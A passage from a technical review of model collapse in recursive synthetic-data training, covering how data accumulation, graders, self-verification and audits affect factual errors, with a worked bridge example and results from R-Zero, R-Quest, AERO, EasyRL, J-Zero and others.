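The difference is easy to see in a model that learns only an average and a spread. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the known results for both cases. If each round trains only on n new samples from the last model, the variance eventually shrinks to zero and the average wanders without limit. If the samples accumulate, the variance that remains on average, as a share of the original, settles at

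αₙ = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 100 samples per round, that is 98.4%. If each round's data replace the previous round's, with the same sample size, a typical run loses about 1% of its variance each round, so half is gone after about 70 rounds. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved for simple models of this kind that collapse is certain unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data are kept.

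Accumulation protects variety but doesn't correct errors. If the pair that dates the bridge to 1928 enters the file in the first round, it stays there in every later round, along with the real documents.

Several papers examine how much real data a loop needs if it doesn't keep all its data. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, found that a constant share of real data is enough for a loop to converge. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share always fails in the long run, and that a constant share does better than a shrinking one when the total amount of real data is equal. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), however, concludes that small fixed shares don't stop collapse and that loops need more human data than earlier work implied. These proofs use simplified models and different measures of success,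 so they don't yield a percentage that a developer could adopt.

The second of these results is compatible with the case for accumulation, even though the real share of an accumulating file also shrinks. After nine rounds that each add as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start, only a tenth of the file is real. But each new batch is also only a tenth of the file, so a bad batch can do little harm. In a loop that discards its old synthetic data, a new batch makes up a growing share of the training data.

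Synthetic data can also be harmless when there is no feedback loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that, in networks of models that train on one another's output, a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its source is stable. Distillation from a single fixed teacher meets this condition. The student may inherit the teacher's errors, but they don't drift because there is no feedback.

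### Eight meanings of one term

The results above measure different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse:

- a catastrophic increase in error on real data
- any increase in that error
- error that grows without limit
- variance that shrinks towards zero
- a change in how much a model gains from more data
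- the loss or blurring of whole categories in the data
- the loss of rare content
- the appearance of content that the original data would not contain

Papers that define model collapse differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In one study of computer-generated faces, a measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser's team concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

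Even a single paper can switch between definitions. The *Nature* paper's introduction defines collapse as first the loss of rare content and later the loss of resemblance to the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that its language-model results count as collapse mainly under the last definition on the list, since perplexity levelled off. They also object that many alarming results depend on deleting all earlier data after each round, which they consider unrealistic for leading laboratories. They still consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

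None of the eight definitions of collapse is based on the rate of false statements. The last, which concerns content that the original data would not contain, comes closest, but such content can be nonsense or even true. A finding of no collapse therefore doesn't show that a training loop preserves factual accuracy.

### Facts that fail before fluency

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, measured factual accuracy directly. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia passages, replacing 25%, 50% or 100% of them with continuations written by the previous round's model. After each round they tested the model on 100 questions in each of five subjects: general facts about the world, world religions, geography, US history and world history.

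They describe three stages. At first the model keeps its knowledge and follows instructions. Then its answers become less accurate but keep the right form, often with high confidence. Finally, accuracy falls to about the level of guessing and the text becomes incoherent. In runs of about 14 rounds, the second stage began late with 25% synthetic text, around the middle with 50%, and early with 100%. With 100%, the model also reached the third stage.

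In their example, a question about ancient India asks what two social groups jointly opposed. When trained on 50% synthetic text, the model chose the correct answer, Brahminic orthodoxy, in the rounds shown from 1 to 4. By round 6 it had switched to "legalistic asceticism" with a probability of 90%, which rose to 98% by round 11. The example is not clear-cut, because the model had also chosen a different wrong answer before any of this training.

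A model that has lost the right answer but still answers every question will give a false one instead, so here losing a fact also adds an error. That error need not have appeared in the training text, which consisted of general Wikipedia passages and continuations of them.

Keisha's team also trained the model on passages about world religions and tested it on that subject. Accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points per round instead of 0.84, or less than 1 point over 14 rounds instead of about 12. So a model may retain facts in areas that its training text still covers.

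No grader checked the synthetic text in these experiments, so they don't show what would have survived a filter. The experiments were also small, using one model of about a billion parameters. A score on 100 questions is uncertain by up to ten points either way, so the round in which each stage begins is approximate.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale, training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, but for only one round and with only light filtering. Text that a model had rephrased from web pages did no visible harm. Textbook-style text that a model had written from keywords did worse than web text, whether used alone or as two thirds of a mixture. When it made up one third, the mixture did better than web text alone once the training set was large enough. They measured how well the models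 predicted human-written text and did not count factual errors, but the results suggest that synthetic text is better training data when the generator has a document to work from.

### A loop with a grader

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when a grader filters every round. Their mathematical model is linear regression, in which an answer y depends on a question x through an unknown true parameter θ\*, plus random noise. The grader has its own estimate of that parameter, θ_c, and accepts an example if

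|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r is the range of error that the grader allows around its own estimate, and σ_c is an allowance for ordinary noise. The generator writes examples, the grader only accepts or rejects each one, a new model trains on only the accepted ones, and the process repeats.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) notes that this set-up reduces to estimating separate averages, so a single average can show how it works. Suppose the road bridges around Aldermere average 100 metres in length, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. A model trained on a few real bridges estimates the average at 90 metres. In each round, it generates a very large number of bridge lengths around its estimate, with the same standard deviation. The grader estimates the average at 104 metres and accepts lengths within 10 metres of that. The next model's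 estimate is the average of the accepted lengths.

The second column of this table shows that loop. The third shows it with a stricter grader, and the last shows it with a grader whose estimate is exactly right.

| Round | Grader at 104, accepts within 10 | Grader at 104, accepts within 5 | Grader at 100, accepts within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 100.3 | 102.9 | 97.2 |
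| 2 | 102.9 | 103.9 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 103.7 | 104.0 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 103.9 | 104.0 | 99.9 |

With the grader's estimate at 104 metres, the first round brings the model's average close to the true average, but only by coincidence of the numbers chosen. Later rounds move it past the true average to the grader's estimate. This can happen even if no accepted example is wrong. Lengths of 112 and 88 metres are equally plausible for a real bridge, since each is 12 metres from the true average, but the grader accepts the first and rejects the second, which raises the model's average.

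Yi's team prove that this is the general outcome. If θₖ is the model's estimate after k rounds, its expected squared distance from the grader's estimate is at most

ρ²ᵏ × (expected squared distance at the start) + sampling noise

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, so the model then converges to θ_c. A stricter grader gets there faster, as in the third column, but doesn't change the destination. Even with a perfect grader and unlimited examples, one round isn't enough.

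A single round reduces variance but adds bias. Suppose two developers each start from a small sample of real bridges, and their models estimate 90 and 110 metres. One round with the grader at 104 moves these estimates to 100.3 and 105.7. The average squared error falls from 100 to about 16. The original error was all scatter around the correct average of 100. The midpoint of the two estimates is now 103, and this bias accounts for more than half of the remaining error.

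Filtering helped because the grader was much closer to the truth than either model. If the developers had started with better models, at 98 and 102 metres, one round would have brought them to 102.3 and 103.4 and raised the average squared error from 4 to more than 8. Further rounds would have brought both models to 104 and the error to 16. Repeated filtering therefore helps as long as the grader has information that the generator lacks, but it makes a generator worse if the generator is already more accurate than its grader.

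If the grader also learned in training that the bridge opened in 1928, this result implies that more rounds can't bring back the right date. But the theorem is about a number that can move gradually, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that its assumption of one true parameter may not fit language at all.

### The image and news experiments

Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on more complicated models. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. A separate classifier scored the generator's images for realism, and the researchers retrained the generator on the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds with a classifier trained on 60,000 real images, the best generator had an FID of 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. FID measures distance from real images, so lower is better. When they retrained the generator without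 filtering, image quality fell severely.

Graders trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and some of those loops stopped improving early or got worse. This is the closest the experiments come to testing the problem the theorem describes with biased graders. Even the best loop's generator performed worse than the one trained on real images, partly because the loop's grader tended to reject digits that were harder to draw.

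The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, and XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and software kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around the starting level.

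The filter in this experiment had the reference answer for every article, so it resembles rejection sampling more than a language model grading from memory. Both the filter and the final test counted shared words. A summary with the wrong date can share nearly all of its words with a correct summary, so the result supports the prediction of early gains but provides little evidence about factual errors. The unfiltered loop didn't collapse in this test either, so the test can't show whether filtering prevents collapse.

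An earlier paper, *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a simpler problem with two labels and found that even an imperfect grader can prevent collapse. Yi and colleagues say the outcome in that setting switches abruptly from complete failure to perfect accuracy. The errors there were random label flips, which average out, unlike the consistent errors that a biased grader lets through.

### A model that checks itself

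In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that errors grow exponentially in a training loop without enough real data. They also give a proof that appears to show that a model can prevent collapse just by using its internal confidence to filter its own outputs, with no external check, even when all the training data are synthetic.

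The two theories are consistent once we specify which model does the checking. In the method Sumit and colleagues describe, the original model scores several candidate answers to each prompt and stays fixed throughout the loop. In the bridge example, the grader's estimate would therefore be the same as the first model's, 90 metres, and the loop would stay at 90. The error would never exceed its starting value, so the loop would not collapse. It also would not improve, because the grader would add no information beyond what the first model already had.

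The self-verification proof limits how far later models drift from the first model, while Yi's theorem concerns how far they end up from the truth. The proof doesn't require the first model to be right, so a model that wrongly dates the bridge to 1928 at the start could satisfy the guarantee and keep the error forever. The comparison between the two results is loose, since a confidence score is not the same as an acceptance range around an estimate.

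A pipeline that uses each new model to grade its own outputs has no fixed point of this kind. Sumit and colleagues tested a simple version that kept the half of the current model's answers in which it was most confident. After five rounds, the model was more overconfident than when a random half was kept, and accuracy was almost the same, at 56.2% and 56.4%. They ran the test only once and offer it as a warning.

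In their unfiltered loop, overall accuracy barely changed over five rounds, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy on the fifth of answers that the model was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A filter that keeps only confident answers would therefore let through more errors in the last round than in the first. Models that grade themselves have also got worse in other experiments, over more rounds.

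### Filters that remove the rare content

A grader can also cause the loss of variety that it is supposed to prevent. The theorem about convergence to the grader's estimate doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the generator's noise stays the same in every round. In the bridge example, every model generates lengths with a standard deviation of 10 metres. But once the estimate reaches 104, the accepted lengths have a standard deviation of only about 5.4 metres. If the next model learned both its estimate and its spread from the accepted lengths, one round would cut the spread by about half.

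Qiao and colleagues prove that this continues when a biased filter always keeps a fixed share of the candidates, those closest to some preferred target. The average converges to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, even if the real data and all earlier rounds stay in the dataset. Without a filter, accumulating data in this way preserves nearly all of the variance. With the filter, the variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then slowly.

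Qiao's team are mainly concerned with organisations such as hospitals and banks, which can compare synthetic records only with their own. A hospital that treats few patients with a rare disease would discard realistic synthetic records of it because they don't resemble the hospital's own. The team propose a shared reference that several organisations compute together without exchanging raw data. Graders that reject every unfamiliar, unsourced fact, as some did in the experiments by Metales and Grabenheinrich, would presumably narrow a training file in a similar way.

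Even a perfect grader doesn't fully solve this. Sheen and Zhou analyse a grader that measures each answer's exact distance from the truth and accepts answers within a set limit. Tightening the limit can still make the trained model worse, because fewer examples remain and they may no longer represent the questions the model has to answer. When the generator's own error is large and its answers vary little, the grader mostly accepts answers to questions the generator already handled well, so the new model learns little.

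Some randomness in the generator therefore helps. Suppose the model estimates the average bridge at 90 metres and the grader accepts answers within 5 metres of the true 100. If the answers have a standard deviation of 10 metres, about 24% pass, and all of those are closer to the true value than the model's estimate. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, fewer than one in a million pass. Too much randomness makes the accepted answers noisier, so a moderate amount works best.

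Sheen and Zhou also found that the harm from a tight limit depends on whether training updates all of the model's parameters or only some. When training updated only some, the error first fell and then rose as the limit tightened, because errors in the frozen part affected both which examples passed and what the model learned from them. When training updated all the parameters and the limit was tight enough relative to the randomness, each round shrank the original error by a constant factor. This agrees with the last column of the bridge table, where the grader's estimate is exactly right.

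There is still little evidence from realistic training. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues repeatedly continued pre-training language models on text written by earlier models. Accuracy fell consistently when the share of synthetic text in the training data was high, and realistic curation of that text only partly offset the decline.

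## Whether errors grow over repeated rounds

Developers train over many rounds because they hope each round will build on the results of earlier ones. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) make this part of their definition of self-improvement in the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. Errors carry over in the same way. Whether their total rises depends on how many old errors each round removes, how many new ones it adds, and whether old errors cause new ones.

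### Fading, accumulating and compounding

Let Eₖ be the share of facts that a model has wrong after round k. A simple description of the next round is

Eₖ₊₁ = sEₖ + b

Here b is the share of facts that become wrong for reasons unrelated to existing errors. s is the number of wrong facts each existing wrong fact leaves behind, counting itself if it survives and any others it causes.

- Errors fade if s is below 1. The total then settles at b/(1 − s), which is zero if no new errors arrive.
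- Errors persist if s is 1 and b is zero, so the total stays where it is.
- Errors accumulate if s is 1 and b is above zero, so the total rises by the same amount every round.
- Errors compound if s is above 1, so each round adds more than the one before.

An error can cause others in at least two ways. If a model wrongly learns that the Aldermere Bridge opened in 1928 instead of 1931, it may, as a grader, reject the correct date and accept a false claim that the bridge's tenth anniversary was in 1938. Wrong training answers can also make a model worse at a whole subject, so that it mislabels many questions unrelated to the original mistakes.

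### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose 3% of facts are wrong in a way the grader never catches, because it makes the same mistakes. In each round, the generator also makes new errors on 5% of facts. The grader catches 80% of those, so new errors on 1% of facts get through.

If the grader stays fixed and gets a fresh chance at each error, it also catches 80% of the errors left over from earlier rounds. For these errors s is 0.2 and b is 1%, so they settle at 1%/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25%. Adding the 3% that it never catches gives a total of 4.25%.

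If each student becomes the next grader and accepts whatever it has learned, an error that gets through once survives every later round (s = 1). Even if each grader still catches 80% of new errors, the total rises by one percentage point a round and reaches 13% after ten rounds.

If people also audit the facts at the start of each round and remove a quarter of the wrong ones, s falls to 0.75. The total then approaches 1%/(1 − 0.75) = 4%.

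| After round | Fixed grader | Student becomes next grader | Same, with an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 3.25% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 4.25% | 8% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 4.25% | 13% | 3.9% |

The audited loop ends with a slightly lower error rate than the loop with the fixed grader, even though the audited loop's grader is worse, because people can remove errors that no grader in the loop would catch. But to remove a quarter of the wrong facts by random checking, people would have to check a quarter of all the facts in every round.

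Errors do not compound in any of these loops. If every ten existing errors also caused one new error per round, s would be 1.1 in the loop without an audit, and the total would reach about 24% after ten rounds instead of 13%. With the audit, the total would still level off, at about 5.7%.

It is optimistic to assume that each round gives the grader a fresh chance to catch an error. A grader will often give the same verdict when it sees a claim again, and an error it has missed once is more likely than average to be one it always misses. If the grader stays fixed, errors could therefore accumulate for many rounds before the total levels off at the errors the grader accepts as correct.

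### R-Zero and questions without answers

Researchers have tracked the quality of training data over several rounds mostly in mathematics, where a model can invent its own questions. R-Zero, a method that Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in 2025, starts with two copies of one model. A questioner writes mathematics problems, and a solver answers each of them several times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and agreement is the share of attempts that give that answer. The questioner earns the highest reward when agreement is 0.5, which should mean the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. The solver then trains on the problems with agreement between 0.3 and 0.8 and is rewarded for matching the pseudo-label. The updated pair starts the next round.

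No step in this loop checks whether a problem makes sense. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 problems from each of the first five rounds of an R-Zero run with the small model Qwen3-4B-Base. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether each problem was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Of the round-five problems that the agreement filter kept, 27.6% were valid.

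An invalid problem has no right answer, so it is not itself a factual error, but the pipeline still attaches an answer to it and rewards the solver for giving that answer. In a larger set of R-Zero training problems that Li and colleagues had labelled, the most common faults were contradictory conditions (29% of the invalid problems), no solution (27%) and ambiguity (24%).

The filter raised the odds that a problem was invalid from 1.5 to 2.6, a factor of about 1.7, whereas a useful filter would have lowered them.

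The likely reason is that ambiguous questions produce middling agreement among the solver's answers. Suppose the solver answers "When did the Aldermere Bridge open?" with 1931 all ten times. The filter drops the question as too easy. "In what year was the Aldermere Bridge built?" could refer to the start of the work or its completion, so the solver might answer 1928 six times and 1931 four times. Agreement is then 0.6, so the filter keeps the question, with 1928 as its pseudo-label. An ambiguous question can split the answers like this at any difficulty, whereas a valid one must be just hard enough. The questioner's reward makes the problem worse because it is also highest when the solver's answers are split.

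Li and colleagues tested whether invalid problems harm the solver by training the same base model separately on two sets of 1,273 problems. Both sets contained the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, while the second set used versions that GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired, trying to keep their subject and difficulty. Before this training, the model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on the original set barely raised the average, to 46.54, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.91.

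However, the repaired set also had two thirds more valid problems, so some of the gain may come from them and not from the removal of the bad ones. A third model trained on only the 766 valid problems would have separated the two effects.

### Ten rounds with a validity check

R-Zero's average score peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten, well below where the model had started. The benchmarks were the same throughout, so the solver had got worse. The pseudo-labels also got worse. By round ten, the most common answer was correct for only 2.06% of the valid problems. That figure counts missing answers as wrong, so part of the decline in label accuracy may come from the solver failing to produce usable answers.

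These results fit the definition of compounding in one respect, because bad problems weaken the solver, which then mislabels good problems too. They don't show that every round did more damage than the last. For instance, the share of valid problems had recovered to 49.0% by round ten.

Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, adds a check on validity. Before the first round, they train the solver on 1,943 problems labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, so that it learns to return "INVALID" when a problem is faulty. During the loop, the solver judges each new problem nine times. If more than half of the verdicts are "INVALID", R-Quest discards the problem and reduces the questioner's reward. A second check penalises the questioner for writing repetitive problems.

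With both checks, the average score reached 51.92 in round ten, 17.32 points above R-Zero's. The share of new problems that were valid rose from 88.0% in round one to between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four on. GPT-5.6 Sol both supplied the training labels and judged the outcome, so R-Quest may partly have learned to match that model's judgments of validity, including its mistakes. The benchmark scores, which don't depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, also suggest improvement.

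The check was far from accurate. On 297 problems that Li and colleagues had set aside, the round-ten solver rejected 86.4% of the invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy was 72.9%, which implies that it accepted only about 59% of the valid ones. Wrongly rejecting a valid problem does little harm when the pipeline can generate another, so a strict check suits this kind of pipeline better than it suits one with a limited supply of questions.

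The other fault in R-Zero's data was repetition. The five most common types of problem made up 17% of a sample in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero penalises problems that share wording, but the questioner could avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same exercise, and one type of problem ended up in 22 separate groups. R-Quest uses a frozen copy of the base model to check whether two problems are the same exercise, which held the five most common types to 24% in round five. When Li and colleagues removed this check, scores declined mildly in later rounds but stayed above the base model's, whereas scores collapsed when they removed the validity check.

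Even in the successful loop, the most common answer was correct for only 54.7% of valid problems in round ten, so a solver can keep improving while nearly half of its labels are wrong.

### Falling and rising label accuracy

*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall in label accuracy but no fall in scores. In its loop, one model writes 1,000 problems per round, attempts each 16 times, and keeps those on which its answers vary moderately. AERO bases the label on two new solutions rather than on the most common answer. It tells the model in turn that each of its two most common answers is wrong, and has it solve the problem again each time. If both new solutions reach the same answer, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the solver doesn't train on the problem.

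Gao and colleagues compared these labels with majority-vote labels for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the answers of another model, DeepSeek-R1, as the reference:

| Round | Majority vote correct | AERO's check correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 50.9% |

By round five, nearly two thirds of the majority-vote labels were wrong by this measure. AERO's labels were better, perhaps partly because its check drops problems when the two new solutions disagree, and those problems are probably the hardest. But AERO's accuracy also fell by more than 20 points.

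Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to the questions, which become harder as the model improves. The model's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 45.7 to 48.5 in its best round, so it was not generally getting worse. However, Gao and colleagues did not have the models from different rounds label the same set of problems, which would show how much of the decline comes from the questions. Like R-Zero, AERO selects problems to which the model gives inconsistent answers, so a growing share of them may also have been invalid. DeepSeek-R1's answers to invalid problems would not be a reliable reference.

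*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test with a method called EasyRL. The problems come from an existing collection with known answers. The model first trains on 2,000 easy problems with their answers. It then attempts each of 18,000 harder problems twice without seeing the answers. If the two attempts agree, their answer becomes the pseudo-label. If they disagree, the model reviews its attempts and gives a final answer, and the pipeline keeps the less uncertain of these cases. The remaining problems carry over to the next round, and the 2,000 easy problems stay in the training data throughout.

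Because the pool is fixed and has known answers, Yu and colleagues could measure label accuracy in two ways. They had each round's model label problems from the full pool, and they also checked the labels it gave to problems that earlier rounds had left over:

| Model | Full pool, round 1 | Full pool, round 3 | Leftover problems, round 2 | Leftover problems, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.9% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
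| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 46.5% | 29.5% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.7% | 25.3% | 18.4% | 13.9% |

All three models became better at labelling the full pool, but the labels that entered training in later rounds became less accurate. The accuracy of new labels can fall by almost half in one round even while the model improves, so a change in the questions could explain much of AERO's decline.

The leftover problems were "harder" in the sense that the smallest model had already given conflicting answers to them. Earlier rounds had taken the problems on which its answers agreed, so later agreement on the rest was weak evidence of a correct answer. The average difficulty of the leftover problems it labelled rose only from 6.7 to 7.0 on the collection's ten-point scale.

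R-Zero's scores fell on fixed benchmarks, so harder questions can't explain the decline. EasyRL differs from R-Zero in two ways that probably matter. People had already assembled its problems, so few should be invalid, and correct answers to 2,000 of them guided training in every round. Its main runs were also short. The smallest model's score rose from 32.6 before training to 40.3 after three rounds, then went to 40.4 and 39.5 in the next two. Yu and colleagues suggest that this change may reflect accumulated label errors. R-Zero's score peaked in round three, so an experiment that stopped there would not have shown its collapse.

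### Changing the grader between rounds

In the invented example, the error rate was stable until the student became the grader, and then it rose. But several real loops have improved by updating the grader. In *Questioning the Questions*, freezing the validity check after its initial training lowered R-Quest's best score over five rounds from 51.64 to 49.93. A tenth of each round's training data came from the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled at the start, so the updated check didn't simply accept whatever the solver had learned.

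In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train the grader without new outside labels. A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and the grader scores the answers. The grader then trains on pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them rather than by score. In one type of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has been trained to answer tasks. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

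Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 checked these rankings. It preferred the solver's answer in 87.9% of cases in the first round and about 66% in later rounds. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, so most of those rankings were backwards. From the fourth round on, it preferred the assembled answer in more than half of cases, rising to roughly 70 to 80% by the later rounds. A loop can evidently survive a period in which half of the grader's training pairs are mostly wrong, as long as the other half are mostly right.

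J-Zero's scores rose through all ten rounds. On benchmarks with checkable answers, the average went from 44.91 to 54.38. With a frozen grader, scores kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, with a best average of 52.72. On writing and other open-ended tasks, the solver reached 20.81 with the trained grader and 16.37 with the frozen one. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver eventually exhausts the distinctions a fixed grader can make.

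They measured benchmark scores and preferences, not the number of false statements. Their pairs also wouldn't correct a shared factual error. The challenger and the solver start as the same model, so if that model has wrongly learned that the Aldermere Bridge opened in 1928, both will probably write 1928. Splitting the question into subtasks won't change the date. The grader would learn to prefer the better-written of two answers that both give the wrong year.

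*RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the invented loop in which each student becomes the next grader. It trains a model to find the region of an aerial photograph that meets a request, such as a safe place for a helicopter to land. Software cuts out the chosen region, and a frozen copy of the previous round's model judges whether it fits the request. An outside model graded only at the beginning. Over six rounds, accuracy on test images rose from 63.2% to 71.3%, though the last round added only half a point.

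Errors didn't build up over these rounds, probably because the grader looked at the evidence each time instead of relying on what it had learned. Checking a proposed region is also easier than finding one. Before training, the model found the right region in 43.9% of cases, but recognised it in 66.7% when Yao and colleagues showed it to the model. The reward also needed a rule against very large regions, which are more likely to contain the target. Without that rule, test accuracy was 65.9%.

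These updated graders all had information from outside the student model: labelled problems, the way the answers were produced, or the photograph. When Sumit and colleagues had each new model select its own most confident answers without such information, accuracy was no better than with random selection.

### From mathematics to facts

Most of these experiments concern mathematics, and factual errors probably behave differently. A solver works out a mathematical answer afresh each time, so a mistake in one round may not recur in the next, which keeps s low. A model has to recall the date a bridge opened, so a wrong date it has learned has a good chance of surviving each round.

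False facts may be less likely to compound, because one wrong date doesn't make a model worse at dates in general, whereas bad training problems seem to have made R-Zero's solver worse at mathematics. A wrong fact can still do some harm, since newly learned names interfere with what a model knows about similar ones. The number of isolated false facts seems more likely to grow steadily than exponentially, but this is an inference from how the errors arise, not a measured result.

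The experiments on factual accuracy described earlier each leave out one part of the loop. Keisha and colleagues tracked accuracy for about 14 rounds, but no grader checked the text. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured how false claims pass from a grader to a student model, but their student models didn't write the claims for the next round.

The repeated loop closest to ordinary facts concerns products in an online shop. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (Kulkarni, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read attributes, such as a suitcase's pattern or lock type, from photographs. The model first learned from 120 product listings that GPT-4o-mini had labelled. It then answered each question about 5,000 unlabelled listings seven times. If more than half of the answers agreed, that answer became the pseudo-label. After training on these labels,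 the model produced a new set, and the process repeated.

The outcome depended on how the model used the labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that matched the majority reduced accuracy on a manually verified test set from 75.1% to 66.5%. Preference training increased it to 85.7%, using pairs of one answer that matched the majority and one that didn't. Kulkarni attributes the decline to a small model writing very similar answers and then reinforcing its early mistakes by training on them.

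Fine-tuning on labels for 1,000 listings raised accuracy to 78.5%, but all larger sets gave lower accuracy. With preference training, accuracy rose with each increase in the number of listings. Kulkarni gives only final results, which don't show whether the damage from fine-tuning grew from round to round.

Part of the difference may come from how each method handles unanimous answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer all seven times, fine-tuning reinforces it. Preference training needs a rejected answer to set against the preferred one, so it skips questions with unanimous answers. The loop would then neither further reinforce nor correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

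## Where in the pipeline to check, and what each check catches

If the model that writes the data and the model that grades it make the same mistake, they can't reliably remove it. Someone has to compare the data with outside evidence, such as the town record showing that the Aldermere Bridge opened in 1931. A developer can do this at six points: before generation, when testing the grader, in the accepted examples, in the rejected examples, in the trained student, and between rounds.

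Many published audits cover benchmarks rather than training data. In *AQuA* (2026), for example, GPT-5-mini filtered 7,200 questions about ambiguous images. Half were for training and half for evaluation, and people then checked every question in the evaluation half. The same methods can be used on training data, but the error rates may differ.

### Prompts, sources and stored answers

A fault at this stage can spread to many examples, as when a wrong stored answer makes rejection sampling discard every correct one.

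Comparing stored answers with those of several models can reveal errors. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, software flagged a question when at least half of the models gave the same answer and it differed from the stored one. GPT-5.4 then searched authoritative sources and concluded that 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked had a wrong stored answer. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. This method saves human time, but it misses any wrong answer that most models would also give. The 23.8% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmarks, because the flagged questions weren't a random sample.

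Stored answers can also be incomplete. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026), models extracted facts from documents, and a benchmark counted any fact missing from its list as wrong. Based on samples judged by two AI graders, the documents supported an estimated 20.5% of the "wrong" facts extracted by a Qwen model and 15.8% of those extracted by GPT-4.1. No person checked the graders' judgments.

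A source may change after the generator has used it. For *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from ten people's conversations with an AI companion. They rewrote the conversations late in the project, which changed some facts, but the questions they had already prepared still contained the old facts. A question might refer to a Tuesday when the message it cited now mentioned a Wednesday. A model auditor found faults in 51.3% of the 3,312 questions. Rewording questions to match the messages reduced this to 39.2%, and replacing some of the remaining faulty questions reduced it to 28.8%. Storing a fingerprint of the source text with each question would have let software list the questions that needed rewriting.

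### Detecting synthetic text in the sources

A developer may also want to know whether a model wrote the source text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, describe a detector that works on a whole collection of documents. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences become rarer, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. Model-written text tends to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare sequences and less disagreement. The score is the collection's distance from human text:

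s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f holds the three measurements, μ holds their averages in a sample of text from before AI writing was widespread, and Σ describes how they vary together in that sample.

The threshold for raising an alarm needs to be set on clean text that wasn't used to fit the detector's score. When Myakala and colleagues used the same 15 documents for both, the detector wrongly flagged 21.1% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples, against a target of 5%. When they set the threshold with a separate pool of 100 documents, the rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six domains they tested. Most of these samples came from templates rather than real documents, so the rates are only a rough guide.

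The comparison between three models would take about 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on one processor core without optimisation. Using it only on borderline parts of the collection reduced the computation by about 62%. The detector also tests whether a model wrote the text, not whether the text is true, so it could flag an accurate model-written page about the bridge and pass a human-written page with the wrong date.

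### The grader, on known errors

Because random samples of good data contain few wrong examples, researchers often test graders on planted errors. A developer might take 200 correct answers about Aldermere, change a date or name in half of them, and count how many altered answers the grader accepts and how many unaltered ones it rejects. The same set can test every later grader for the price of a few hundred model calls. (The complement-pair test needs no labels, but it proves only some of the errors that two models share.)

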